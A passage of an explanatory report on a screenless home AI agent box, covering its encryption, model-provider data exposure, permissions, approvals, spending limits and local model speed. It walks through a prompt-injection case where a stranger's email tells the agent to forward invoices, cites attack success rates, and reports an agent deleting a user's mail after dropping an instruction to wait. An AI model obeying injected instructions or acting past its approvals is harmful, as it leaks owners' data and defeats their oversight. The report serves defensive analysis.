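| The box fetches calendar entries | The calendar company, then the model provider | The broadband company: as above |
| The box opens the booking page | The dentist and any booking service, then the model provider | The broadband company: as above |
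| The box reports back | The phone and the Otto app | Otto: as before. Apple or Google: that a notification arrived, and perhaps its text |

The model provider can read the content at more stages than the calendar company or the dentist. The calendar company already holds the calendar, so it learns little from the agent's visit except that a program looked at next week. The model provider may learn that the owner sees a divorce lawyer on Tuesday at three, because the box adds the calendar entries to the text it sends for the next step. The dentist gets a name, a phone number and the household's network address, but no information about the lawyer's appointment.

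Otto could reduce this exposure by doing some of the work on the device. The box could work out the free hours itself and send the model only those. It could also keep passwords out of the prompt by filling them in after the model requests a login. OpenAI says Dots already does this with saved passwords. Otto's maker says credentials stay on the box, which suggests a similar design, but it hasn't described how the agent logs in or how much of a calendar the agent passes on.

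### How the phone and the box agree on a secret

Otto uses two protocols from the messaging app Signal for the link between phone and box. X3DH creates a shared secret key, and the Double Ratchet then derives a new key for each message.

*The X3DH Key Agreement Protocol* (Marlinspike and Perrin, 2016) describes X3DH, a protocol for two parties who communicate through a server and may not be online at the same time. X3DH relies on the Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each device has a private key and a public key computed from it. Each device combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both get the same result. Someone who has seen only the public keys can't feasibly compute that result.

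Otto doesn't specify which device begins, so let the phone (P) contact the box (B). The box has already uploaded three kinds of public key to the server: a permanent identity key (IK), a signed prekey (SPK) that it replaces every week or month, and a supply of one-time prekeys (OPK). The phone downloads one of each and checks the signature. It then creates an ephemeral key (EK), for this exchange only, and calculates:

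```
DH1 = DH(IK_P, SPK_B)
DH2 = DH(EK_P, IK_B)
DH3 = DH(EK_P, SPK_B)
DH4 = DH(EK_P, OPK_B)
SK  = KDF(DH1 || DH2 || DH3 || DH4)
```

The last line joins the four results and uses a key derivation function (KDF) to turn them into a 32-byte secret, SK. The first message from the phone includes the phone's public keys, so the box can calculate SK too. The server can't work out SK, even though it has handled every public key.

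DH1 and DH2 use the identity keys, which ties the secret to these two devices. DH3 and DH4 provide forward secrecy, so someone who later steals the identity keys can't reconstruct the old secret. The devices delete the ephemeral and one-time private keys after use.

All this assumes that the phone has the box's real identity key. A malicious server could give each device a key it had generated itself, set up a separate shared secret with each, and read everything that passed between them. Marlinspike and Perrin warn that unless the two sides compare identity keys through some other channel, they have "no cryptographic guarantee as to who they are communicating with". They suggest comparing short codes by hand or scanning a QR code.

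The box has no screen to display a code, but Otto could print one on a label or have the two devices exchange keys over the home network. Its announcement doesn't specify which method it uses, if any, and the promise that Otto can't read the messages depends on this. Even if the devices verify each other's keys, a hostile server can still block messages. It can also withhold the one-time prekeys, which weakens forward secrecy at the start of a conversation.

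### A new key for every message

Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt (2025), in *The Double Ratchet Algorithm*, take over once the devices share a secret. Each device keeps a chain key (CK), from which it derives a message key (MK) and the next chain key:

```
MK(n)   = KDF(CK(n), 1)
CK(n+1) = KDF(CK(n), 2)
```

The sender encrypts one message with MK(n), then deletes that key and the old chain key. The function can't run backwards, so a thief who copies today's chain key can't recover yesterday's messages, but could calculate all the later keys in the chain. To prevent this, each message also carries a Diffie-Hellman public key, which a device replaces when it receives a new one from the other side. The devices mix the new Diffie-Hellman results into their chains, so a thief who no longer has access can't calculate the new keys.

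This recovery needs traffic in both directions, and an agent may write for hours without getting a reply. Suppose an intruder copies the box's keys at midnight and then loses access, and the box sends ten progress reports before morning. Each report has its own message key, but the intruder can calculate all ten from the copied chain. The box starts a chain that the intruder can't calculate only after the phone sends something back, perhaps just an automatic receipt.

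Forward secrecy also protects less here than in a messaging app set to delete old messages. It is meant to stop an attacker who records encrypted traffic and later breaks into one of the devices from decrypting that traffic. Otto One stores the chat history, so an attacker who got into the box could read it there.

The protocols protect text in transit, but an agent needs readable text once it arrives. CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant* gives an example from OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found a publicly accessible control panel where the operator had left the credentials for linking a new device to a Signal account. Anyone who found the panel could have read the private messages without breaking any encryption.

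### Protection against quantum computers

Signal has moved on from the two protocols that Otto names. Both use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. An attacker could record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once such a machine exists. *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* describes Signal's first response, a successor to X3DH that adds a quantum-resistant secret at the start of a conversation.

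In October 2025 Signal extended the protection to the rest of the conversation. *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025) explains that the main difficulty was size, because the new method exchanges pieces of data of more than 1,000 bytes each, while the old keys were 32 bytes. Signal splits these pieces into chunks that travel with ordinary messages, and the recipient can rebuild the whole from any large enough set of chunks. Signal then combines the resulting keys with those from the Double Ratchet, so an attacker has to break both systems.

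Otto's announcement doesn't mention quantum-resistant encryption. If the description is complete, the link resembles Signal's older design. This hardly matters for a dental appointment, because the information will be worthless long before anyone can decrypt it, but medical or legal matters can stay sensitive for decades. Otto could add the newer protection in a software update, but that wouldn't protect messages someone had already recorded. The model provider's access is still the larger risk for most owners, because it exists today.

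### Who supplies the model, and what they keep

Otto promises that its servers carry only ciphertext, or encrypted text, between the phone and the box. That promise doesn't cover the traffic between the box and the model, which could differ between the two ways of paying.

An owner who buys model use through the Otto app is probably using Otto's account with the provider. Otto has to count the tokens, and the simplest way is to route each request through its own servers, where it could read the prompt. Help Net Security notes that Rabbit's OS3 works this way, so when an owner asks for a summary of a contract on a laptop, both Rabbit and the model provider receive the text. Rabbit promises to keep no copy. Otto could avoid handling the text by giving each box a temporary key to contact the provider directly. Otto doesn't say whether its gateway runs on the box, on its servers or on both.

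Otto charges a monthly fee to let owners use their own API key. With that key, the box could contact the provider directly. The owner would also have a contract with the provider and could choose the provider's privacy settings. But using one's own key doesn't prove that the traffic bypasses Otto. An owner could check with a router that logs connections, which would show whether the box contacts the provider or Otto, but not what it sends.

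The model provider would often see the owner's name in the prompts, along with other names such as the dentist's, even if Otto sent many customers' requests through one account. The shared account might hide the owner's name only when the prompts don't include it.

How long the text is kept depends on the provider and the type of account. In 2025 OpenAI kept text sent through its API for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and didn't train models on it unless the customer opted in. Google reserved the right to use text from the free tier of its Gemini API to improve its products, and human reviewers could see some of it. These terms change often, so owners should read the current version before they connect a mailbox.

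A court can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025 a US judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary API traffic until late September, but not customers with a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store the text after answering. *Agents on the Desktop* recommends choosing a provider with such a policy as one way to protect privacy. An owner who uses Otto's account would rely on whatever terms Otto has negotiated.

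An agent such as OpenClaw can use a consumer subscription instead of an API key, but different terms then apply. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* says the company collects data from users including the network address, the time zone, and the date and time of each request. Even without the text of the requests, those records could show when an always-on agent runs the household's automations.

### Notifications, updates, billing and integrations

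Otto acknowledges that notifications, software updates, billing and some third-party integrations also need the cloud. Each exposes something different.

A phone notification normally passes through Apple's or Google's servers. Otto could send an empty signal that wakes the app, which would then fetch the encrypted message and decrypt it on the phone. If it put the text in the notification instead, a message like "Your appointment at the fertility clinic is confirmed" would be readable on those servers. The company hasn't said which method it uses.

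Otto signs its updates so the box can check that a new version comes from Otto and reject one that an attacker has altered. But a signed update could still copy messages after the box decrypts them, if Otto changed its policy, a new owner took over or a criminal stole the signing key. Any product with automatic updates carries this risk, and refusing updates would be worse for a machine that opens web pages all day. The claim "Otto can't read your messages" therefore describes only the current software, and customers still have to trust the company.

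Otto needs a name, a payment method and a token count for billing. Detailed token counts would show when the agent was busy, though they reveal nothing about its tasks.

The integrations are harder to assess because Otto doesn't list which of its 2,000 connections need the cloud. When an owner connects an account such as Google Calendar, the service usually issues an access token, a long code that lets a program in without the password. If the box stores this token and contacts the service directly, the credentials stay at home, as Otto promises. But some services send new events only to a public web address, which a box behind a home router doesn't normally have. A server then has to receive the events and may also hold the access token, so someone in a data centre could have access to the account.

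### Theft, failure and the end of the company

Local storage brings some risks that a cloud service would handle for its customers. A burglar who steals an Otto One also gets the agent's memory, the chat history and the logins. Disk encryption would make the data very hard to read, especially if the owner had turned the box off by unplugging it. *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*, from Freedom of the Press Foundation, advises journalists who fear a raid that disk encryption works best when a device is off.

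Otto's announcement doesn't cover disk encryption. If the disk is encrypted, the box needs the key to restart after a power cut, and it has no keyboard for typing in a passphrase. A security chip inside the box could supply the key automatically, but then a stolen box would also unlock its disk when the thief plugged it in, leaving only the system's login protections. Otto could instead have the owner approve each start from a phone, but then the agent would stay down after a power cut until the owner noticed.

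Unpairing erases the owner's data, but a stolen box can receive a remote command only if it goes online. The safer response is to cancel the box's access at each connected service, revoke the API key and change any password stored on the box. The owner should also stop trusting messages from the old box, because a thief who extracted its identity key could impersonate it.

Otto says the user's keys never leave the device, which is good for privacy but means Otto can't restore them. If a new phone can pair only after the old one has been unpaired, an owner who loses the phone may also lose the agent's memory. A second paired device, such as a laptop with the Otto app, might prevent this.

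A failed drive would destroy the same data, though mail and calendar entries would remain with the companies that host them. An encrypted backup would solve the problem without giving Otto access, if the owner kept the key somewhere else. Otto's announcement doesn't include one. A technically skilled owner could copy the files to another disk if Otto allows access to the Debian system underneath.

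If Otto closed, the relay, the model use sold through the app and the cloud-based integrations would stop. The agent might keep working with the owner's API key and direct connections, depending on how much of the gateway runs on the box. Otto has not publicly committed to releasing its relay software or unlocking the machines if it closes. Losing security updates would be less obvious than losing the app but more dangerous, because an outdated browser with standing access to a mailbox is an easy target. Unless the owner could install another maintained system, it would be prudent to disconnect the accounts and switch the box off.

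## What the agent may do, and who decides

Quinn Finney, Otto's co-founder, describes Otto OS as what an agent needs "to be trusted with the job". Otto can only partly make an agent trustworthy, because the quality of the agent's work depends mostly on another company's model. But the software on the box carries out the model's requests, so it can refuse a request, ask the owner first or cut the agent off. This limits the damage when the model makes a mistake.

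### Four restraints

Product announcements often run four restraints together, although they prevent different mistakes.

| Restraint | What it settles | What can enforce it | A mistake it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Which accounts and tools the agent can use | Otto OS, or the service that holds the account | Deleting files the agent only needed to read |
| Approval | Whether a person must confirm an action first | Otto OS, or the model if it has instructions to ask | Sending a careless draft to a client |
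| Spending control | How much money the agent can spend, and on what | A bank, card company or digital wallet | Ordering 40 of something instead of 4 |
| Usage limit | How many tokens the agent can use | Otto's gateway or the model provider | Reloading a broken web page all night |

A limit on an agent is only as reliable as whatever enforces it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to go through her inbox, suggest what to delete and wait for her decision. This had worked on a small test mailbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the earlier conversation, which dropped the instruction to wait, and it began deleting her mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

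Yue's approval rule existed only as a sentence in the text that the model received. If the host program had blocked every deletion until she pressed a button, losing that sentence would have made no difference. Read-only access to the mail service would have prevented the agent from deleting anything even if the host program had failed.

Otto says Otto OS enforces the agent's permissions and limits. Such rules belong in software outside the model, but how much protection they provide depends on details Otto has mostly not published.

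### Permissions and approvals

An Otto One can't use an account until the owner connects it. The level of access then determines what the agent can do in that account. Google, for example, lets a program request permission to read mail but not to send or delete it. Google enforces that limit itself, so an agent with read-only access that misreads an email can't send anything from the account, whatever commands the model sends to Otto OS. Otto hasn't listed which of its connections have a read-only version.

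Owners can also connect a less sensitive account. In The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, the reviewer who tried Meta's agent app, Muse, and OpenAI's Dots connected a Gmail account used only for shopping. Withdrawing a permission later works less well, because the agent may have saved notes on what it read. Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* advises people who stop using an agent to wipe its memory as well as disconnect their accounts.

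Approvals are harder to enforce outside the model when an agent uses a browser than when it uses a connection. For a connection, Otto OS receives a labelled request such as "send email" and can hold it until the owner agrees. A browser request is just to click on part of a page, and the same kind of click can open a menu or make a purchase, so often the model itself has to judge what the click will do.

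OpenAI faced this problem with Operator, a browsing agent it released in January 2025. Willison noted that the demonstration version often stopped for confirmation, and that OpenAI's staff took over the browser to enter card details. The *Operator System Card* lists confirmation before critical actions as one layer of protection, alongside refusals of high-risk tasks and active monitoring. OpenAI trained the model to recognise when it should ask for confirmation. In the company's tests, the model asked in about 92% of the cases where it should have, so about one risky action in twelve would have gone ahead without confirmation.

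Makers rarely publish which actions trigger a request for approval. Rabbit promises that OS3 will ask before "sensitive" actions but, as Help Net Security points out, doesn't list them. Otto hasn't published a list. Buyers would want to know whether sending an email, accepting a calendar invitation, or deleting a file the agent created requires approval.

*Agentic Capability Report* (Kazlauskas, 2026) found that only two of 45 browser agents, from Amazon and OpenAI, could complete a purchase and check with the user first. The report comes from Decodo, which sells tools for collecting web data. Its scores start from how clearly vendors describe a feature, so an agent may have more safeguards than its documentation suggests. The count is also out of date, since it was made in August and xAI's Grok Bot can now make purchases and requests approval for each one, according to techAU's *Grok Bot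 can now go shopping with your money*.

### Money and tokens

Whoever provides an agent's means of payment can enforce controls on its spending. After the owner approves a purchase, Grok Bot receives a card number that works only for that payment. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for Dots in November 2026, requires a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint for every purchase. The payment network then creates substitute credentials, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now buy things for you with your credit card*, OpenAI expects people eventually to set limits by amount, category or period and let the agent buy within them.

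A single-use card prevents further charges to the same number, but the agent can still choose the wrong product, and the owner can still approve it.

Banks also check agents' purchases. Around Black Friday, the advertising agency Dentsu gave Muse and Dots access to a credit card and told them to spend no more than $80 on a toy or $150 on running shoes or a kitchen appliance. The agents placed 22 orders for $1,845.64, according to Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access*. The bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud, and Dentsu had to clear them by hand. These were false alarms, because a bank looks for unusual patterns and doesn't know what the cardholder told an agent to buy. This outside control is still valuable because neither agent could overrule it.

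Retailers and airlines can also block an Otto One's purchases, even if its owner has granted every permission the device offers. One retailer blocked all 158 requests that Dentsu's agents made to its site, and Engadget reports that Amazon, Delta and United Airlines ban purchases by agents.

Otto hasn't described a card or wallet of its own. An owner could get similar protection from a virtual card with a low limit, which many banks offer. The owner would also have to remove stored cards from any shop accounts the agent uses, because a $50 limit on the virtual card wouldn't apply to purchases charged to a family credit card already on file.

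Otto describes usage limits more clearly than any other restraint, since its gateway controls token use. A limit would have stopped the misconfigured heartbeats that cost some OpenClaw users $20 overnight. But if a limit stopped an agent mid-task, the agent might have cancelled the old flight without booking the new one. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI bringt seine Dots-Agenten nach Deutschland* reports that when a Dot reaches its daily limit, its owner can still chat with it but can't start new tasks in other threads.

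A usage limit does little to prevent harmful actions, because many of them use few tokens. Forwarding an email might take three calls to the model, each with 20,000 tokens of context, for a total of 60,000. That is a quarter of what the earlier example used to move one dentist appointment, so a limit low enough to prevent the forwarding would also prevent most useful work.

### What a separate machine protects

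The security argument for giving an agent its own machine is that the agent can damage or leak only what it can reach. On the owner's laptop, it may reach personal files and a browser already logged in to the bank, the employer's systems and online shops. A new machine contains none of these, so moving the agent there puts them out of its reach.

Each step is sound, though the box normally shares a home network with the laptop, so it may be able to open a shared folder or a network drive that has no password. Most households can fix this easily.

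However, a separate machine is not enough to make the agent safe, because many of the things most people need to protect are not on their laptops. Their mail, calendar, documents and money are in online accounts, and a personal agent needs access to those accounts to be useful. Once the owner connects them, the agent can misuse them as easily from a box as from a laptop. Yue's OpenClaw ran on a Mac mini, a popular choice for a separate machine, but this did not protect her inbox.

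ClawGo (2026) makes a stronger claim for its $249 handheld device, which runs OpenClaw. It says the device creates a physical "air-gap" that lets the agent work without touching the user's "sensitive local data". In computer security, an air-gapped machine has no network connection to the systems it is meant to be kept separate from. ClawGo's announcement lists Wi-Fi and a SIM connection, so the device is not air-gapped in this sense.

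The narrower claim about local data is sound as long as the user never copies that data to the device. But ClawGo also promotes the device for organising schedules and tracking expenses, which requires the user to supply data by connecting an account, typing it in or pointing the device's cameras at a receipt. ClawGo lets users save the agent's state and restore it after a mistake, which can repair a broken configuration but can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

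The same limit applies to PlugClaw, which TrustKernel recommends for replying to messages. The isolation doesn't protect messages that come from online accounts. AMD, which also promotes agent computers, warns in a footnote that giving an agent like OpenClaw access to "any system" may have unforeseen outcomes, a warning that also covers dedicated computers.

Thoughtworks restricts OpenClaw on its own managed machines. Its *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* treats isolation as a choice about what the agent may access and what the owner could tolerate losing. It still recommends a separate machine as the first step, and advises people to treat that machine as disposable and assume that an attacker will get in. An Otto One is harder to treat as disposable after a few months, when it holds the agent's memory and a collection of logins.

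Thoughtworks considers limits on network access the most underrated protection. The owner lists the sites that the agent needs, and a firewall blocks the rest. Heute's *19-Jähriger baut KI-Computer ohne Bildschirm* reports that Ghost's Core, the $3,499 rival, has a firewall that monitors every network access by its agents. A short list suits an agent with one narrow job better than a personal agent, whose next task may require a site that isn't on the list, such as a dentist's. If the list includes Gmail, information can still leave through it.

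### An email that the agent takes for an order

Thoughtworks borrows a test from Willison, who calls the combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and external communication the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can receive a stranger's instructions, find something private and send it out. Permission to read and send email gives an agent all three.

Suppose an Otto One prepares a briefing overnight from its owner's inbox, and an email from a stranger tells AI assistants to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The model receives the email in the same input as the owner's instructions and has no certain way to tell them apart. It mistakes the email's text for an order and asks to forward the invoices. Encryption between the phone and the box doesn't prevent this, because the email arrives through the mail service.

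Permissions stop the agent from forwarding the invoices if it can read mail but not send it, and has no other way to pass them on. The browser may give it another way, because it could enter the invoices into a form on a web page. If the owner has deliberately allowed the agent to send mail, permissions won't stop the forwarding.

Requiring approval stops an email to a strange address if Otto OS holds every outgoing email and the owner notices the address. A request made at three in the morning waits on the owner's phone. By seven there may be a dozen requests, most of them reasonable, and an owner in a hurry to get to work may miss the strange address.

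The spending control doesn't stop the forwarding, because nobody is buying anything. The usage limit doesn't stop it either, because forwarding uses far fewer tokens than the briefing was going to use. If the email had told the agent to buy gift cards, the spending control might have stopped the purchase, but a read-only mail permission wouldn't have.

The two restraints that can prevent this theft also make the agent less convenient. An owner who gives broad permissions and turns off approvals has to rely on the model to recognise the false order.

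### How often false orders work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models about 272,000 times. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Every model failed at least sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

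The rule about the final answer makes the result especially relevant to a screenless computer. An owner who reads only the morning briefing could find nothing wrong with it and never learn about the forwarded invoices. A log of every action would help if the owner read it.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that repeated attempts can make an attack more likely to succeed. In one test, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface while an automated attacker tried to mislead it. Without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker's success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with the safeguards on. In a coding test, the attacker failed every time.

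If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed. The lower figure suggests that attempts consistently failed in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to how safe a particular task is. The comparison with coding is also unfavourable to personal agents, which spend much of their time on web pages.

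These tests probably overstate the danger from any one email, because the attackers could try again and learn from the results, while someone who sends a mass mailing learns little about a particular household's agent. But mass mailings cost little to send, and a message that worked 0.5% of the time would still succeed 500 times if 100,000 agents read it.

Newer models have replaced the ones in both tests and may resist attacks better, but the differences between models are likely to stay relevant longer than the individual results. In the competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest, so an owner who switches to a cheaper model to save on tokens may also lose some protection.

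### Do owners read what they approve?

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But people who approve almost every request have little reason to keep reading them.

*Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that 17% of participants paid attention to the permission screen when they installed an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

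People do heed some warnings, though. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of security certificate warnings, but only about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. Certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites, which may have taught people to dismiss them. An agent that requests approval for trivial things could teach its owner the same habit.

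Experienced users of AI agents seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching and stepping in is a reasonable way to supervise a programming agent during the day, but the owner of an Otto One is often asleep or out while it works.

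An approval rule can also fail when the user hasn't approved anything. James Frakes of Los Angeles, who sells vacant land, had Muse answer enquiries on Facebook Marketplace. He let it follow up with buyers who stopped replying without asking him first, but told it to flag any offers or negotiations. Muse did well for a couple of days, then overnight sent the message "$1" to a dozen buyers, though his plots typically cost $20,000 to $100,000. Asked about the case, a Meta spokeswoman pointed Hindustan Times to a similar one, which she called a "display error" that put incorrect characters into outgoing messages. She said the company had fixed it.

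Frakes had set a sensible limit, but it depended on what kind of message the agent was sending. The agent sent these messages as nudges, although a buyer could easily read "$1" as an offer. If Meta's explanation applies to his case, the model may have written a normal message that a later fault garbled. Approval would then have helped only if the app had shown him exactly what it was about to send. A simple software rule that held any outgoing message containing a price would have worked under either explanation.

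Approval requests seem most useful when they are rare and come just before an action that is hard to undo. The reviewer for Hindustan Times asked Dots to cancel several subscriptions but to leave the final click to a human. The agent found the right pages, sent an alert when it was ready and finished the job after the click. Each request concerned one clear decision. On an Otto One, a request to send an email would need to show the full address and the attachments on the phone, because the owner has no other screen to check them on.

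### Giving the agent less power

An agent that can do less needs fewer approvals. OpenAI says Dots use read-only tools for background research. According to Hardwareluxx, these tools can't send messages, change content or control the computer, and a Dot needs separate approval to pass work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the owner's machine. AI Central's *The Integration of Autonomy* explains that owners can set rules for which actions a Dot may take independently, but must change passwords themselves. That exception is sensible because an agent that could change passwords could lock its owner out.

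Otto could offer the same division, with read-only access for scheduled jobs such as the briefing and broader access for tasks the owner has just requested. An owner who has just made a request is more likely to notice when the agent does something else.

Dots hide saved passwords from the model, which addresses a different risk. *1Password wants AI agents to handle logins without ever taking a peek* (Mangalam, 2026) describes 1Password's version of this. An agent that never receives a password can't repeat it to a stranger, but after the login it can do whatever the website allows. Hiding the password wouldn't have stopped the invoices in the earlier example from going out, because the agent already had access to the mailbox.

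A more thorough approach separates reading from acting. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model plans a task from the owner's request alone, and a second model reads emails but can't use tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks forbidden uses, such as sending an invoice to an address that appeared in a stranger's message. The system completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without these protections.

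That is a small sacrifice for a much stronger guarantee, although someone has to write the rules, and a rule that is too loose lets the invoice through. An owner could crudely imitate the design with two agents on one Otto One, if Otto OS can keep their permissions separate. One agent would read the inbox and write summaries that only the owner sees, while the other would make bookings without access to mail. The dentist's confirmation email would then no longer update the calendar automatically, so the owner would have to tell the second agent the new time.

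## Otto Pro and running the model at home

Otto Pro, announced alongside Otto One, is meant to run the model on the device itself, so that the owner's prompts can stay at home. It costs $1,499 with 32 GB of memory, $1,999 with 64 GB and $2,499 with 96 GB, and storage rises from 512 GB to 2 TB. Preorders opened on 10 November 2026, and Otto expects to deliver the first machines in the first quarter of 2027. For now, its speed can only be estimated from calculations and tests of similar computers.

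### The processor and the memory

Reports disagree about the processor. *Otto представляет Otto One* names AMD's Ryzen AI 9 HX 370, while other coverage names the cheaper Ryzen AI 7 350. Both are laptop chips with built-in graphics, which handle most of the computation when running a model. The HX 370 has 12 processor cores and 16 graphics cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arctic's $1,400 AMD Strix Point fanless mini-PC hides under your desk*. AMD lists eight of each for the 350. The memory sizes don't settle which chip the computer uses, because even the 350 supports up to 256 GB.

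The type of memory affects writing speed more than the choice between these chips does. The 350 has two memory channels and works with either ordinary DDR5-5600 or the faster LPDDR5X-8000. Arctic's fanless computer pairs the HX 370 with the faster memory, while a small Slimbook PC pairs it with DDR5-5600, according to Notebookcheck. Otto Pro's 32, 64 and 96 GB would match pairs of standard 16, 32 and 48 GB modules, which suggests ordinary DDR5, but Otto hasn't confirmed this.

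### Will the model fit?

A model's parameters take up a predictable amount of memory:

```
memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8
```

Developers usually release a model with 16 bits per parameter, and people who run it at home compress it to about 4. The 13.5 GB given earlier for a model with 27 billion parameters assumes 4 bits. At 16 bits, the same model would take 54 GB.

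Files labeled "4-bit" are larger than the formula implies because they keep some parameters at higher precision. The blog post *Llama-bench on some consumer-grade AI hardware* lists one such file, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 7.52 billion parameters, at 4.62 GiB (about 4.96 GB), or 5.3 bits per parameter. At the same rate, the 27-billion-parameter model would need nearly 18 GB.

The model also needs memory for its context, since it stores intermediate results for every token it has read. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, keeps a growing store of this kind in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each of those layers stores two sets of 4 × 256 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the total is:

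```
16 × 2 × 4 × 256 × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes per token
```

On top of the parameters, the model needs about 2 GB of memory for a task with 30,000 tokens of context and about 17 GB for its full native context of 262,144 tokens. AMD (2026) recommends roughly 24 GB of graphics memory to run this model comfortably. The 32 GB Otto Pro could provide that by sharing its main memory with the graphics, leaving about 8 GB for the operating system, the browser and the agent. That should be enough, except for very long contexts.

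### How fast can it write?

A model reads its parameters from memory to produce each token, so the memory sets a ceiling on writing speed:

```
tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token
```

Two channels of DDR5-5600 each make 5.6 billion 8-byte transfers per second, for a total of 89.6 GB per second. At 13.5 GB read per token, that allows at most 6.6 tokens per second. With LPDDR5X-8000, the bandwidth would be 128 GB per second and the limit 9.5 tokens per second.

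A mixture-of-experts model has a much higher ceiling because it uses only a few groups of its parameters, called experts, for each token. It still has to keep all the experts in memory, because the next token may need different ones. The table applies both formulas at exactly 4 bits per parameter.

| Model | Memory for parameters | Read per token | Ceiling with DDR5-5600 | Ceiling with LPDDR5X-8000 |
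|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, all used | 4 GB | 4 GB | 22 tokens/s | 32 tokens/s |
| 27 billion, all used | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 6.6 tokens/s | 9.5 tokens/s |
| 70 billion, all used | 35 GB | 35 GB | 2.6 tokens/s | 3.7 tokens/s |
| 30 billion, 3 billion used | 15 GB | 1.5 GB | 60 tokens/s | 85 tokens/s |
| 120 billion, 5 billion used | 60 GB | 2.5 GB | 36 tokens/s | 51 tokens/s |

The more expensive versions of Otto Pro are therefore mainly useful for mixture-of-experts models. The 64 GB version could easily hold an ordinary (or "dense") model with 70 billion parameters, but few people would want to use it at 2.6 tokens per second.

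### What similar machines achieve

Tests on other computers support the formula, but the measured speeds are below the maximums it predicts. *Running LLMs Locally* (2026) tested an older AMD laptop chip with about 50 GB per second of memory bandwidth. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, generated 12 tokens per second, while a dense model with only 8 billion parameters generated 5.3. Another mixture-of-experts model, with about 3.5 billion active parameters, generated only 4.65, so the design doesn't guarantee speed. The software may have handled that model badly.

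*Strix Halo (Ryzen AI Max+ 395) LLM Benchmark Results* is more useful for predicting Otto Pro's speed. It covers a larger AMD chip with a theoretical bandwidth of 256 GB per second, of which the tester measured about 215. A dense 24-billion-parameter model generated 13.6 tokens per second, very close to the maximum that bandwidth allows for a model of about 15 GB. The 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model generated 66.3 tokens per second.

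DDR5-5600 has 35% of that chip's theoretical bandwidth. If speed falls in proportion, an Otto Pro would generate about 4 tokens per second with a dense 27-billion-parameter model, which is around reading pace, and about 23 with the mixture-of-experts model, which is comfortably faster. An owner's test of the HX 370 in *Help Me Make Up My Mind (FW13 Ryzen AI 9 HX 370)* is a little less encouraging. A 14-billion-parameter model generated only 7.1 to 7.8 tokens per second, even with memory a third faster than DDR5-5600. It ran at the same speed on the processor cores as on the graphics, so the owner concluded that memory was probably the bottleneck.

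The blog post with the Gemma file tested both chips that Otto Pro might use. The HX 370 generated 21.2 tokens per second and the 350 only 6.7. Since both chips can use the same kinds of memory, something else must explain most of the threefold gap. The 350 machine may have had only one memory module, which would halve its bandwidth, or it may have run less suitable software. An Otto Pro with a single module could generate at most 3.3 tokens per second with the 27-billion-parameter model, so it's worth checking before ordering that Otto fills both memory channels.

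Multi-token prediction can beat the ceiling. The model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks all the guesses in one pass through its parameters, so when the guesses are right, it gets several tokens for one reading of memory. AMD used this to run Qwen3.8-27B on the larger chip at up to 24.5 tokens per second, above the ceiling of 19 (256 divided by 13.5). Scaled down to DDR5-5600, that would be up to 8.6 tokens per second. Otto Pro would probably be slower than this, because checking guesses takes computing power and its graphics are weaker. The technique also helps mixture-of-experts models less, since the guessed tokens may need different experts.

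### Reading the context

Agents read far more than they write, and reading speed depends mainly on the processor's computing power, because the model can process many input tokens in each pass through its parameters. In the Gemma test, the HX 370 read 569 tokens per second and the 350 read 291, close to the two-to-one ratio of their graphics core counts.

The larger AMD chip has 40 graphics cores and processed 317 prompt tokens per second with the dense 24-billion-parameter model. Scaled by core count and model size, the HX 370 would process about 113 with a 27-billion-parameter model, and the 350 about 56. If a task began with 30,000 tokens of context, the owner would wait more than four minutes on the HX 370 and nearly nine on the 350. With the mixture-of-experts model, the waits would be about two and four minutes, respectively. These estimates are optimistic because the tests used prompts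 of only 512 tokens, and models slow down as the context grows.

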